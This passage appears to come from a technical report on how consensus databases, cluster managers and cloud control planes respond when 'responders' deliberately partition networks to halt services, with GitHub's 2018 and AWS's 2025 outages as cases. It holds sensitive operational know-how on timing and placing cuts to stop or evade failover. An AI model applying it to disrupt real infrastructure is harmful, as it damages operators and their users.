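- **0 to 10 s.** The servers send one another heartbeats every two seconds, and those that have to cross the cut go unanswered. D still acts as leader. It adds new writes to its log and copies them to E, while clients that asked for a majority's confirmation wait. A, B and C have no leader and accept no writes.
- **About 10 s.** The election timeout runs out on A's side, and one of the three servers calls an election. At about the same time D marks all three as inaccessible, finds that it can reach only two votes of five, and steps down. Its clients get errors.
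- **By about 12 s.** A, B and C typically have a new leader. It copies any newer writes that it finds on the other two, refuses clients' writes until it has finished, and then resumes normal service.
- **After that.** D and E cannot elect anyone. MongoDB's client software automatically retries certain writes once, and if the retry fails, the application has to deal with the error.

These times are approximate. The two sides run separate timers, so the new leader may take over shortly before D steps down. An etcd cluster with default settings would go through the same stages in a second or two.

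If responders had instead split the network into AB, C and DE, D would have stepped down at about the same time, but no other server could have replaced it. A client would see much the same thing in both cases until about the twelfth second, when writes resume on A's side of the three-two cut. To verify a halt, responders therefore need to wait longer than an election normally takes and then try a write inside every piece of the network. The test write must require confirmation from a majority of servers, because MongoDB can also confirm a write that only the leader has saved.

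Ordinary applications go through such elections regularly. Davis and colleagues report that MongoDB's hosted service runs about 200,000 replica groups, that half of them hold an election in any given week, and that about half of those elections are unplanned. Developers therefore have good reason to write software that waits and retries. Its users may see little sign of a halt for the first ten seconds or so.

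### Writes whose outcome the client cannot know

A client whose write was in progress when the network broke gets either an error or no answer, and can't tell from either whether the write took effect. For example, D, the leader in term 7, might have just saved entry 41 and sent it to the other four.

If only E received the client's write, the new leader on A's side overwrites both copies once the network heals, as in the earlier example, and the write is lost.

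But A may also have saved the entry and lost only its acknowledgement in the cut. A new leader on that side needs votes from A, B and C, and A rejects any candidate whose log lacks entry 41. If B and C lack it, only A can win. Once A commits an entry of its own in the new term, entry 41 commits too, and the write takes effect even though D never confirmed it.

The client cannot tell these cases apart. In Davis and colleagues' pseudocode, a leader that loses its position while a client is waiting returns only "not leader", and they note in a comment beside that line that the command may or may not have succeeded. A program that treats the reply as a failure and repeats a payment could pay twice. Ongaro and Ousterhout propose that clients number their commands, so that the service can recognise a repeat and return the original result.

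During a complete halt, the fate of an uncommitted entry stays undecided. If the network splits into AB, C and DE while only D and E hold entry 41, no leader can commit or overwrite the entry. After the links return, the entry commits if D or E wins the election, but disappears if A wins with the votes of B and C. Responders therefore can't assume that a command that timed out during the halt has failed, because it may still take effect after they lift the halt. In MongoDB, the command is perhaps more likely to take effect than to disappear, because a new leader first looks for newer writes on the servers it can reach.

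MongoDB's *Rollbacks During Failover in Atlas* explains that Atlas, the company's hosted service, by default confirms a write only after a majority has it, and that a change of leader cannot undo such a write. If a customer asks for the leader's confirmation alone, D could report success throughout the first ten seconds for writes that it later has to reverse. MongoDB names network partitions as a frequent cause of these reversals, or rollbacks. By default, it saves the reversed writes to files that an operator can inspect. In the forum question *Info about a replica set to temporarily have two primaries*, one operator reported finding such files from a 30-second window in which an application could not locate a leader.

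ZooKeeper clients can also be unsure whether their sessions are still valid. Programs often use ZooKeeper to hold a lock or to show that they are running, by creating a record that lasts only as long as their session. According to Apache ZooKeeper's *Sessions*, the servers delete these records when a session expires, but a client on the far side of a partition learns of the expiry only when it reconnects. Until then, its software reports that it has lost the connection. Ending an ordinary session requires the agreement of a quorum, so in a complete halt the servers cannot expire these sessions, and the locks stay with their old holders.

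### Stale reads from an isolated leader

After A's side elects a new leader, D may still answer reads from its own copy until it steps down. If an administrator revokes a stolen password through A during that time, D may still report the password as valid to a program that checks it. This is a stale read, which returns an old value after a newer write has finished.

Stale reads of this kind require a working majority elsewhere. In a complete halt, no node can commit newer writes, so D's committed data remain the latest. If responders make the cuts one after another, stale reads can still occur while the remaining majority continues to commit writes.

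Raft's original safeguard is for the leader to exchange messages with a majority before it answers each read. On the minority side this exchange never finishes, so D returns nothing. The exchange also adds a round trip to every read when the network is healthy. Davis and colleagues found that most Raft implementations either accept this delay or do not guarantee fresh reads. MongoDB accepts the delay. When a client requests a fresh read, the leader writes an empty entry to its log and waits for a majority to store it.

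A leader lease avoids the round trip. Course notes from Stanford describe it as a promise by the replicas not to acknowledge another leader for a set time. While a quorum's promises last, no other leader can commit a write, so the leader can answer reads by itself. In the version Ongaro sketched for Raft, each heartbeat renews the promise. The leader counts from when it sent the heartbeat, and a follower counts from when it received it. With a ten-second lease, if D sends its last successful heartbeat at 0 seconds and A receives it at 0.1 seconds, D stops answering reads at 10.0 seconds and A may vote for another candidate from 10.1 seconds.

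This works only if the two clocks run at nearly the same speed. If D's clock ran at half speed, D would count ten seconds while twenty passed. A could help elect a new leader soon after the tenth second, and for almost ten seconds D could return stale data. Designers therefore leave a margin. Let Δ be the length of the lease and ε the most that any clock can gain or lose over that time. The old leader stops when its own timer reaches

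Δ − ε,

and the new leader commits nothing until its timer reaches

Δ + ε.

With a ten-second lease and a clock error of up to ten milliseconds, the old leader stops when its clock reads 9.99 seconds, and the new leader waits until its own clock reads 10.01. Even if the old leader's clock is ten milliseconds slow and the new leader's is ten milliseconds fast, the old leader stops by the true ten-second mark and the new one does not start before it.

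Some cloud providers now offer clocks that return an interval, from the earliest to the latest time it could be. A server treats an event as more than Δ old only if the event's latest possible time, plus Δ, is before the earliest possible current time. On the AWS servers that Davis and colleagues used, the average error was below 50 microseconds, so the added wait is a fraction of a millisecond. The main danger is that the true time lies outside the reported interval, in which case an old leader may serve reads while a new one commits writes.

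A cut between regions should not cause this fault in Spanner, because Google keeps its own time servers in each data centre, with satellite receivers or atomic clocks.

### Faults in leases, and a newer design

Many products do not meet the guarantees that leases give in theory. *LeaseGuard*, a December 2025 paper by Davis and colleagues, lists faults in the lease code of two widely used Raft implementations, HashiCorp's and etcd's, that can let an old leader return stale data. Users reported the first of these faults in 2016 and the etcd fault in 2024, and all were still open when the paper appeared. A planner who needs to know that nobody can read old data after a certain second should therefore test the installation rather than rely on the lease's length.

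Leases also lengthen the interruption on the majority side, because a new leader may have to wait for the old lease to expire. In the component that issues leases for the database TiDB, this wait causes about ten seconds without service after any leader fails.

LeaseGuard, the protocol that Davis and colleagues propose, uses the log as the lease. Every entry records when it was created. A leader may answer reads while its newest committed entry is less than Δ old, and a new leader commits nothing until the last entry from earlier terms is more than Δ old. An isolated leader cannot commit, so it must stop answering reads once its last committed entry is Δ old. The same limit applies to a leader whose heartbeats still work but whose disk has failed. Under the older design, such a leader could renew its lease indefinitely without being able to write anything.

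Under LeaseGuard, a new leader waiting for the old lease to expire can accept writes and copy them to followers, then commit them all when the wait ends. It can also answer most reads during the wait, because neither leader is committing anything. It cannot answer reads that depend on entries whose commit status is still unknown, like entry 41 above.

In one LeaseGuard experiment, the old leader crashed and the new one had to wait half a second for the old lease to expire. During the wait, the new leader held 37 log entries that it could not yet confirm were committed, and it answered 9,930 of 10,000 reads. LeaseGuard also raised the test database's capacity from about 1,000 writes per second to about 10,000 by removing the need to check with a majority before each read. The experiment tested a crash, not a partition, so the evidence for an isolated leader comes from the proof, which assumes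 that the clocks' error bounds are correct.

CockroachDB 25.2 introduced a new type of lease that is also meant to shorten interruptions. In Cockroach Labs' experiments, the database recovered from network partitions within seconds. With improvements like these, a responder's cut that leaves a majority connected will interrupt service for less and less time.

### QuePaxa and Meerkat

Most of these delays arise because Raft, and Paxos as most products use it, rely on one leader and must wait for a timeout before replacing it. Cloudflare, which runs a network of more than 330 data centres, has had several incidents in which a missing leader made a service unavailable. *Introducing Meerkat* (Larisch, Halley and Leite, July 2026) describes an experimental service the company developed in response, which stores small but important records, such as which machine may currently write to a database.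 Meerkat uses QuePaxa, a consensus protocol designed to make progress without leader timeouts (Tennage, Băsescu and colleagues, *QuePaxa*, 2023).

In QuePaxa, any replica can propose the command for the next position in the log. Normally a designated leader does so and needs one round trip to a majority. The other replicas wait for a short "hedging delay" and propose only if they see no progress. In Paxos, two rival proposers can interrupt each other forever, since each new proposal number invalidates the last. QuePaxa instead attaches random priorities to the proposals, and the proposers spread information about them among the replicas until one proposal prevails.

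If the leader's attempt fails, each further round has at least an even chance of reaching a decision, no matter how irregular the delays are. After five such rounds, the chance of having no decision is at most 1 in 32.

A badly chosen hedging delay therefore causes some duplicated work but does not stop the service. In Tennage and colleagues' tests, QuePaxa kept its full performance with delays of only a third of a round trip, whereas Raft and Paxos needed timeouts of at least 1.8 round trips to avoid stalling.

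QuePaxa still needs replies from more than half of the replicas at every step. Larisch and colleagues state that a Meerkat replica without contact to a majority cannot complete a consistent read, and writes go through the same procedure. The halting rule for simple majorities therefore applies unchanged, and splitting five replicas into groups of two, two and one would stop Meerkat as it stops Raft. QuePaxa's guarantee of progress assumes that every message eventually arrives, which is not true while responders keep the links closed.

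After a three-two cut, the majority of A, B and C can continue with hardly a pause, even if D was the leader, because they do not have to hold an election first. Cloudflare has tried Meerkat with up to 50 replicas around the world. Constant leader failures in these trials did not raise the error rate, although the service was not yet in production.

Tennage and colleagues point out that someone who can detect each new leader and flood it with traffic can, in principle, halt a leader-based service indefinitely while disrupting only one replica at a time. Responders could try this against a Raft service without closing every path between regions. It should fail against QuePaxa, because the other replicas can carry on without the leader. In tests between regions, the QuePaxa prototype's median delay stayed below 380 milliseconds under attacks of this general kind.

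## How split-brain safeguards respond to deliberate isolation

Isolating a region may only move a service to another region. Engineers usually fear a short outage less than split brain, in which both sides of a partition accept writes and their data diverge. They have built several safeguards that allow at most one side to write, and most of these also try to keep that side running. Emergency responders trying to halt a service want the limit on writes, but keeping one side running works against them.

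The voting rules in a database built on Raft or Paxos prevent split brain on their own. MySQL and PostgreSQL normally rely on a single primary server, which can accept a write without a majority vote. Separate software chooses the primary. A failover manager does this for databases, and a cluster manager does it for any program that should run on only one server at a time. Most of the safeguards below belong to such software.

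### Fencing

Suppose Pacemaker, an open-source cluster manager, controls a cluster with one server in each of five regions, A to E. The cluster's only database runs on the server in E. When responders isolate E, the other four servers have a quorum and could start the database in A, but they can't detect whether the server in E has crashed or is still accepting writes.

Fencing means forcing the old server to stop before another takes over. According to Red Hat's *Fencing*, the most common method is to cut its power, for example with a remotely controlled switch. Another method, fabric fencing, blocks the server's access to a resource such as the network or a shared disk. If the server in E has only crashed, fencing does no harm, and the database is soon running again in A.

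The result of a deliberate cut depends on whether the fencing command can still reach its target. Red Hat tells operators to keep fencing devices off the cluster's own network because they will need the devices when that network fails. If responders cut only the cluster's network, the four remaining servers can therefore move the service by switching off the server in E and starting the database in A. Loss of quorum alone would not have cut power to the server in E.

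If the cut also blocks the fencing device, the four servers cannot confirm that the old database has stopped. Red Hat's *Configure Fencing* describes the same problem with controllers that share a network or power supply with the server they control. If the controller and server fail together, the cluster cannot recover and must stop everything it manages, in case the old server is still running. A cut into two pieces can therefore halt a service even when one piece holds a majority, which does not follow from the halting rule alone.

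Responders can't count on this, because some clusters can fence without sending anything across the cut. Each server has a watchdog, a timer that restarts the machine unless software keeps resetting it. An isolated server stops resetting its timer and restarts. The majority waits for a fixed time, assumes the restart has happened, and starts the database elsewhere. ClusterLabs' *Cluster-Wide Configuration*, the Pacemaker developers' reference guide, gives a default waiting time of zero, which means the cluster never makes this assumption. With a positive value, isolating E moves the service even if responders have closed every path.

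Fencing normally needs a quorum as well. If a five-server cluster is split into AB, CD and E, no group has the required three votes, so Pacemaker is not allowed to fence servers in another group, though an administrator still can.

Two-server clusters are an exception. Corosync, which counts votes for Pacemaker, has a two-server mode that sets the quorum to one, so each server keeps quorum when the link between them is cut. LINBIT, a company that supports such clusters, describes how the two servers can then fence each other in turn until the network returns or an administrator steps in. By default, two-server mode also makes a restarted server wait until it can reach its partner, which should end the loop after one round and leave one server running.

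### Stopping, freezing or carrying on

Pacemaker's no-quorum policy determines what a group of servers does when it loses quorum. The table shows what would happen under each policy ClusterLabs lists if a cut left no group with a quorum.

| Policy | What a group without a quorum does | Does the database stop accepting writes? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop (the default) | Stops every program it manages | Yes |
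| Demote | Turns a primary into a secondary and stops other programs | Yes |
| Fence | Fences all its own servers, by default with a restart | Yes |
| Freeze | Keeps its own programs running but takes over none from other groups | No |
| Ignore | Carries on as if it had a quorum | No, and several groups may try to run it |

The default goes further than the halt of a Raft service. It ends the database program itself, so reads stop too.

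The "freeze" policy keeps programs where they are but lets them run, so its name could mislead a planner. It is safe in an ordinary partition because the majority fences the minority's servers before taking over their work. After a cut into AB, CD and E, no group has the majority needed to fence the others, and a database in E keeps accepting writes from any client that can reach it.

Operators have good reasons to change the default. SUSE, which sells a Linux distribution that includes Pacemaker, recommends "freeze" for clusters of three or more servers that use the shared file system OCFS2. It recommended "ignore" for two-server clusters on an older release. A planner therefore has to check the setting on the cluster.

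### Where the witness sits

A witness breaks ties, so its location determines which side of a cut can keep running. EDB's *Two data groups, active-active* describes a PostgreSQL product with three data servers in each of two data centres. The product uses Raft for certain shared tasks, such as routing connections. A majority of the six votes is four, so losing either data centre stops those tasks everywhere. EDB suggests adding a witness at a third location, which brings the total to seven votes and lets either data centre continue with the witness's vote.

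If a service with two data centres, X and Y, and a witness, W, needs a majority for every write, responders have to separate all three locations to halt it, as with the 2-2-1 layout. If they cut only the link between X and Y, both can still reach W, and whichever wins W's vote continues. Whoever controls W could withhold its vote, but the service would continue as long as X and Y could reach each other.

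If the operator had put the witness inside X to save money, X would have four votes. No cut outside X could halt the service, and Y could never run alone. Following the usual advice to put the witness in a third location therefore makes a service easier to halt as well as more reliable.

Some clusters reach their witness over the Internet. Windows clusters can use a "cloud witness", a file in Microsoft's Azure storage that every server can reach. *Understanding cluster and pool quorum*, from Microsoft, recommends it to customers with Internet access. Two servers at each of two sites plus the cloud witness make five votes. If the private link between the sites is cut, one pair keeps running with the witness's vote. If the public Internet fails at the same moment, each pair has only two of the five votes and both stop.

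Corosync can use an external arbiter, or witness, which is a small server that gives its vote to one group of servers. According to ClusterLabs, when a cluster splits into equal halves, the arbiter can give its vote to the half with more servers connected to it and fall back on a preset tie-breaker. If that half then splits again, the arbiter can move its vote to the other half, provided the other half still has at least 50% of the active servers.

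Suppose four servers have split into two pairs, and the arbiter has given its vote to the first pair. The first pair keeps writing and the second halts. If responders then separate the first pair's servers, the arbiter moves its vote to the second pair, which starts up again. Responders should therefore cut off the arbiter at the same time as they separate the servers.

### Dynamic quorum and the order of the cuts

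Under dynamic quorum, a cluster stops counting members it has lost, so the remaining members need fewer votes for a majority. According to Microsoft, each time the remaining servers confirm that they are a majority, Windows redefines "majority" to mean a majority of those servers. The cluster can then keep running as it loses servers one after another.

With this feature, the order and timing of deliberate cuts can determine whether the service halts. Suppose a service has one vote in each of regions A to E, and responders want to isolate C, D and E.

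Isolating all three at once leaves A and B with two of five votes. They need three, so they halt and can't vote to remove the missing members.

If responders isolate one region at a time, and the service removes each lost member before the next cut, it goes through these stages:

| Newly isolated region | Regions still connected | Votes counted at that moment | Votes needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
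| E | A, B, C, D | 5 | 3 | Continues with 4 votes and removes E |
| D | A, B, C | 4 | 3 | Continues with 3 votes and removes D |
| C | A, B | 3 | 2 | Continues with 2 votes and removes C |

Either way, A and B end up connected and the other three regions are alone, but the service has halted in one case and is still accepting writes in the other.

Responders who made the cuts one at a time could try to stop the last two regions by separating A from B. Under the ordinary majority rule, both would stop, because each would have one vote and need two. But Windows removes one server's vote whenever the number of voting servers is even and there is no witness. In a cluster of two, this leaves one server with the only vote, so it keeps running however responders cut the network, while the other stops once it is separated.

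Elasticsearch, a search engine that stores its data on many servers, can keep running after an even split because it leaves out one vote. According to Elastic's *Voting configurations*, if four servers are eligible to vote, Elasticsearch counts only three of them. An even split then leaves two of the three votes on one side, and that side continues. The same split would halt a four-member etcd cluster.

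Corosync's "last man standing" feature lets a cluster keep running after it loses most of its servers, provided the losses are spread out. The feature is off by default. When it is on, the cluster waits ten seconds after a loss before it recounts. *votequorum.5*, Corosync's manual page on voting by Caulfield and Di Nitto, gives the example of a cluster of eight servers that needs five votes. It loses three servers, recounts, loses two more, recounts, and loses another, and the last two keep running. If all six had disappeared within the same ten seconds, the last two would have stopped.

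With five regions and the default wait, A and B would halt if responders isolated C within ten seconds of isolating D and E, but could keep writing if C were isolated after eleven seconds. Two teams coordinating by telephone could easily miss the ten-second window, so a single automated network change is safer.

Other products behave differently, even when they come from the same company. According to HashiCorp's *Consul Autopilot*, Consul, a coordination service that uses Raft, removes dead servers by default, periodically and when a new server joins. The default minimum number of voting servers is zero. HashiCorp's Vault, which stores passwords and encryption keys, has a similar feature that is off by default. According to HashiCorp's *Autopilot*, Vault waits 24 hours before treating a server as dead, and the operator must set a minimum number of servers. HashiCorp advises setting this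 to the expected number of voters. A five-member Vault cluster that follows this advice cannot shrink below five, so responders could spread the cuts over hours, as long as nobody adds replacement servers that the cluster can reach.

The order of the failures also matters for the Windows cluster with the cloud witness. If the public Internet fails an hour before the private link, Windows should have stopped counting the witness and removed one of the four servers' votes by the time the private link fails. One pair of servers would then have two of the three remaining votes and would continue running.

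### Patroni's failsafe mode

Patroni, the PostgreSQL failover manager, keeps its leader lock in a separate coordination store such as etcd. When the primary fails to renew the lock, Patroni cannot distinguish a failed store from a network split, so it treats the failure as a split and makes the database read-only. Because this happens to every PostgreSQL cluster that depends on the store, responders could stop writes to many databases by halting one small etcd cluster.

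Patroni's failsafe mode is meant to prevent outages caused by a component that holds none of the operators' data. According to Patroni's *DCS Failsafe Mode*, a primary that cannot renew its lock contacts every known member of its PostgreSQL cluster directly. It may continue to accept writes if all of them answer. Otherwise, it becomes read-only.

Suppose the PostgreSQL servers are in regions A and B, with the primary in A, and the store has one vote in each of C, D and E. Responders isolate C, D and E from one another and from everything else, so the store halts. Without failsafe mode, the database stops accepting writes before the lock expires. With failsafe mode, the primary contacts the server in B each cycle, gets a reply, and keeps accepting writes indefinitely. Responders would also have to cut the link between A and B to stop the database.

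Patroni requires replies from all the PostgreSQL servers, not just a majority, because the servers and the store's votes may be in different places. For example, three of five PostgreSQL servers, including the primary, may be in A and the other two in C, with the store's quorum on C's side. After a cut between A and C, the primary can still reach three of the five servers, counting itself, but one of the servers in C can take the lock through the store and become a second primary. Since the old primary cannot get replies from the servers in C, Patroni makes it step down.

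If all of a database's PostgreSQL servers are in A and the coordination store is elsewhere, isolating A normally makes the database read-only. Failsafe mode can also change this result, because it lets the primary keep accepting writes as long as it can reach every member. The mode is off by default, and its setting is kept in the coordination store, so nobody can turn it on after the store has halted. A planner who reads the setting shortly before the cut can therefore rely on it.

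### GitHub's 43-second partition

GitHub had a day-long outage in October 2018 because its failover manager used a quorum and its databases did not.

GitHub stored its non-code data, such as user accounts and discussions of proposed changes, in multiple MySQL clusters. The primaries were in its main data centre on the US East Coast. A failover manager called Orchestrator monitored them and could promote a replica to primary. Orchestrator ran on several servers that formed a Raft group.

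*MySQL High Availability at GitHub* (GitHub, June 2018) describes a design in which no single data centre held a majority of Orchestrator's votes, so the remaining data centres always had a majority between them. If one data centre lost contact with the rest, the Orchestrator servers outside it would elect a leader and promote a new primary. Most failovers took between 10 and 13 seconds.

MySQL was not involved in those votes. A primary waited for a replica to acknowledge each write, but after half a second it could continue without an acknowledgement. The replicas meant to acknowledge writes were in the same data centre as the primary, so a lost connection between data centres may not have caused even that delay.

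GitHub warned in its description that programs in an isolated data centre could still write to the old primary there, and that the data might be inconsistent when the network returned. It was working on a way to fence the old primary from inside that data centre. Even with fencing, it expected a short period of split brain, and it considered the cost of ruling that out very high.

Four months later this happened. GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* gives the sequence, in UTC:

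- **22:52.** During maintenance on optical equipment, the main data centre lost its connection to GitHub's East Coast network hub. The connection returned after 43 seconds. In the meantime, Orchestrator servers on the West Coast and in a public cloud on the East Coast had formed a quorum and begun promoting West Coast databases. When the connection returned, GitHub's applications immediately began sending their writes to the new primaries.
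- **23:02.** Engineers found that many database clusters were in an unexpected state. Orchestrator listed only West Coast servers.
- **23:19.** They paused the building of users' websites and the automatic notifications that GitHub sends to other companies' software, to protect the data they already had.
- **00:05.** They began planning to restore the databases from backups. Several terabytes had to come from remote storage, which took hours.
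- **11:12.** All primaries were back on the East Coast. Dozens of replicas were still hours behind, so users often saw old data.
- **16:24.** The replicas had caught up, and GitHub returned to its original layout.
- **23:03.** GitHub finished processing the backlog, which had included over five million notifications and 80,000 website builds. It had dropped about 200,000 notifications that had expired in the queue.

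GitHub's service was degraded for 24 hours and 11 minutes. Repair took that long because neither coast had a complete copy of the data. The West Coast databases had accepted more than half an hour of new writes before engineers could consider moving back. The East Coast databases held a few seconds of writes that had never reached the West Coast, including 954 on one of the busiest clusters. Discarding those writes would have made recovery much faster, but GitHub chose to keep both sets. Running the databases from the West Coast was a poor alternative because GitHub's East Coast applications could not handle a cross-country round trip for most database calls. GitHub reported that it had lost no user data, although it was still reconciling some writes by hand when it published its analysis.

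At GitHub, a network cut of less than a minute was enough to start the failover, and restoring the connection did not undo it. A responder who tries a one-minute cut as a test could therefore cause a lasting change.

### A quorum that the database never consults

If the network had instead split into so many pieces that no group of Orchestrator servers had a majority, Orchestrator would have halted, as the halting rule predicts, and promoted no new primaries. The existing primaries would have kept accepting writes from applications in their own data centre, so the service would have kept running even though the cut had disabled the software that could move it. GitHub would probably have had much less to repair afterwards.

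Ayende's *Analyzing the GitHub outage* also argues that a partition prevents Orchestrator from changing the primary but doesn't stop the old primary from taking writes. Ayende sells a competing database, which is a reason to discount the comparison with it, but the argument about Orchestrator follows from GitHub's own description.

Patroni is also a separate program with its quorum outside the database, but by default it stops an isolated primary. A PostgreSQL server's permission to write expires under Patroni, whereas GitHub's MySQL primaries kept theirs until someone revoked it. Bloodraven, a small open-source project for MySQL, falls between the two. Its primary fences itself after 20 seconds, but only if it can reach neither the failover manager nor any other database server, according to Bloodraven's *Network partitions*. A primary that could still reach one replica in its own region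 would therefore keep writing.

After its October 2018 outage, GitHub planned to stop Orchestrator from promoting primaries across regional boundaries. This would prevent the split brain that occurred then, but it would not help responders halt a service by isolating its region, because the primary there would remain the only primary and keep serving programs in that region.

A more thorough remedy is to build the voting into the database itself. Ayende thought that sending every MySQL command through Raft would be the proper solution but far too slow for a company like GitHub. Meta (2023) has since built Raft into MySQL and moved a large part of its databases to it, with write performance comparable to the old system's. Those databases have millions of shards and run in data centres on several continents. A Meta primary that cannot get the quorum its Raft group requires has to stop confirming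 writes, so, unlike at GitHub, the location of the voters affects whether isolating a primary halts its writes.

Most companies have not rebuilt their databases like this. Kittrell (2026), in *Orchestrator's Next Chapter*, calls Orchestrator the de facto standard for automatic MySQL failover and reports that the company ProxySQL has taken over its development. Planners will therefore still find MySQL services whose only quorum is in Orchestrator. To halt one of these, responders have to fence the primary, make it read-only, or cut it off from its clients.

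## What keeps running without a majority

Like GitHub's MySQL primaries, many cloud services can work without constant permission from the software that manages them. Cloud providers build them this way so that a fault in that software does not stop the machines. Quorum loss therefore stops some parts of a cloud workload within seconds, some after hours, and some not at all.

### Static stability

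AWS calls this design static stability: when something the system depends on fails, the system keeps doing what it was already doing, although it may miss updates. AWS's *Static stability using Availability Zones* uses EC2, its virtual machine service, as the main example.

When a customer starts a virtual machine, EC2's control plane finds a physical server, allocates a network interface, prepares a disk, generates credentials and installs firewall rules. It writes the results to several data stores and sends the configuration to the server. If one of those stores has no quorum, the new machine may not start.

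A machine that is already running needs much less, because its physical server keeps a local copy of all the data needed to route the machine's traffic. During a control plane failure, the server might not receive a new firewall rule, but existing traffic continues. The machine can still have problems if its disk stops accepting writes, as some disks in Google's Paris region did.

The control plane also handles deleting virtual machines and blocking their traffic with new firewall rules, so responders who want to do either through the provider's normal tools have to do it before they halt the control plane.

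AWS's *Static stability* recommends that customers follow the same principle by keeping spare machines running instead of relying on EC2 to start new ones in an emergency. A service in three zones might run 50% more capacity than it needs, so that any two zones can carry the full load. Such a service could keep running even if it lost a whole zone while nobody could start a virtual machine, so the best-prepared customers are the hardest to stop by halting a control plane.

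### The outage of October 2025

An outage in AWS's Northern Virginia region, US-East-1, tested this design on 19 and 20 October 2025. The fault was in the software that maintains DynamoDB's entries in the domain name system, which translates names into network addresses. DynamoDB itself had not lost a quorum. One copy of the software was running late and replaced a new set of addresses with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old set as out of date, which left DynamoDB's main domain name in the region with no addresses.

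Programs that needed a new connection to DynamoDB could then neither read nor write, so for them the effect was worse than quorum loss. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* gives the sequence, in Pacific time:

- **23:48, 19 October.** New connections to DynamoDB failed. EC2's management software could no longer complete its regular checks on physical servers, because those checks use DynamoDB.
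- **23:48 to 02:24.** The management software's leases on the servers slowly ran out. EC2 does not place new virtual machines on a server without a lease.
- **02:25.** Engineers restored the addresses. The management software now had so many leases to renew that they expired again before it could finish.
- **05:28.** Engineers had limited the incoming work and restarted parts of the software, and every server had a lease again. New virtual machines started, but many had no working network connection because of a backlog of configuration changes.
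- **10:36.** The backlog was gone.
- **13:50.** EC2 had fully recovered.

Virtual machines that were running before the fault stayed healthy throughout these 14 hours, according to AWS. This is good evidence for static stability over most of a day, but weaker evidence for a week-long halt, because DynamoDB itself was unreachable for less than three hours.

Services built on top of EC2 did worse. Redshift, which analyses large datasets, needs DynamoDB to process queries, so it failed at once. In some Redshift clusters, the credentials on the machines then expired, automated software tried to replace the machines, and EC2 could not start the replacements. AWS finished repairing those clusters at 04:05 on 21 October, more than 25 hours after DynamoDB returned.

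Automation also removed working capacity. AWS's load balancers, which spread requests over many servers, began checking new machines before their network connections were ready. The checks alternately failed and passed, and the software kept taking healthy equipment out of service until engineers turned off automatic failover.

The fault also prevented Redshift customers in every region from running queries with ordinary AWS user accounts for about an hour and a half, because Redshift looked up those users' groups through an interface in Northern Virginia. A planner who lists only a service's own voting replicas would miss a dependency like this one and could cause a much wider halt than intended.

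### Kubernetes when etcd cannot write

Kubernetes is widely used software for running programs on a group of servers, called nodes. The programs are packaged in containers, which Kubernetes manages in small groups called pods. Its control plane assigns each pod to a node and records the assignment in etcd. On each node, an agent called the kubelet starts the pods and monitors them.

Once a container has started, the node's operating system runs it, and it answers requests without using etcd. According to Google Cloud, if etcd loses quorum in its Distributed Cloud product, which runs Kubernetes on customers' premises, existing programs continue undisturbed if they do not use the Kubernetes control plane, but customers may be unable to create, change or delete programs for an unknown time.

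All changes pass through the API server, which stores them in etcd. Scheduling, self-healing, scaling and status updates all need the API server, according to the documentation for vCluster, a product for running separate Kubernetes clusters on shared hardware. If a node fails during the halt, its pods do not restart on another node. A service cannot add copies when demand rises, and nobody can move a program or install a new version.

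It is less clear whether operators can still look up the cluster's state. Prometheus Operator's *Etcd Insufficient Members* and *Etcd No Leader*, guides for engineers responding to alarms, each state both that the Kubernetes API rejects reads and writes and that it becomes read-only. Both behaviors are possible because etcd needs a majority for a read that must be current, but can also answer from one member's own copy, which may be stale.

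The result is different if etcd keeps its quorum and the cut only separates some nodes from the control plane. AWS's *Kubernetes pod failover through network disconnections* describes tests of this case on EKS, its managed version of Kubernetes. After 40 seconds without a heartbeat, the control plane marks a node as unreachable. Five minutes later, by default, it can start replacement pods on nodes it can still reach. The original pods keep running because the control plane can't send a stop command to the isolated node, so a cut meant to stop a program could leave two copies of it running.

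Whether this happens depends on how many nodes the cut isolates. In a cluster with several zones, the control plane replaces the pods if it loses contact with a whole zone or with less than 55% of one. It does not replace them if it loses contact with most but not all of a zone, or with every node in the cluster. Clusters of three nodes or fewer are an exception, and AWS warns that other configurations may behave differently from the one it tested. If etcd has no quorum, the control plane cannot record a replacement, so it creates no second copies.

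Responders who can restart a node while its control plane is out of reach can stop most of its containers. When the kubelet restarts, it fetches its list of pods from the API server. If the server doesn't respond, the kubelet starts only static pods, which it manages without the server. An intruder with full control of the node could still start a program without Kubernetes.

Running containers also have no built-in time limit. In Google's product, the certificates that Kubernetes components use to identify themselves expire after a year, but according to Google Cloud, programs that do not communicate with the control plane keep running even then.

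### Databases that accept writes on both sides

A program that survives the loss of its control plane may still need a database, and some databases are designed to keep accepting writes during a partition. An influential example is Dynamo, which Amazon described in 2007. Its designers wanted customers to always be able to add items to their shopping baskets.

Dynamo stores each item on N servers and confirms a write once W servers have saved it. If one of the intended servers is unreachable, another server saves the item and records which server it was meant for. With N = 3 and W = 2, two servers on one side of a partition can accept a write even if all three intended servers are on the other side. After the network heals, the substitute servers send the items to the intended servers, and the application merges any conflicting versions. For shopping baskets, the application kept the items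 from both versions, so a deleted item could reappear.

Apache Cassandra, an open-source database that borrowed much of Dynamo's design, lets the client choose how many replicas must confirm each write. If a table has three copies in each of three regions, an ordinary quorum is five of the nine copies, so separating the three regions from one another stops every write that requires a quorum. With the "local quorum" setting, a write needs only two of the three copies in the client's own region, so writes continue in all three regions.

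If programs in two regions change the same value during the partition, Cassandra keeps the version with the later timestamp and discards the other. By default, servers store an unreachable server's missed writes for three hours. After a longer partition, operators have to run a repair. Cassandra's conditional writes, such as "create this user only if the name is free", use Paxos and stop if they need votes from several regions.

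DynamoDB's default mode for global tables also resolves conflicts by keeping the last write. During the October 2025 outage, AWS customers could still use their replica tables in other regions, although changes to and from Northern Virginia arrived late. All replicas had caught up seven minutes after engineers restored the addresses.

Some applications keep both sides' changes by using mergeable data types, called conflict-free replicated data types. A simple example is a counter that keeps a separate total for each region. Suppose A has counted 5 events and B has counted 3. During a partition, A counts 2 more and B counts 4 more, so A now holds the pair (7, 3) and B holds (5, 7). To merge the pairs, each region takes the larger number in each position, which gives (7, 7) and a total of 14. The result is the same even if messages arrive out of order or more than once.

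Mergeable types cannot enforce a rule that depends on data from both sides of a partition. If an account holds $100 and each side allows a withdrawal of $80, no merge can undo the overdraft. Developers who need such rules usually choose consensus, which a partition can halt. To stop a store that accepts writes on both sides, responders have to shut down its servers or cut them off from their clients.

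### Provisional progress without a strong quorum

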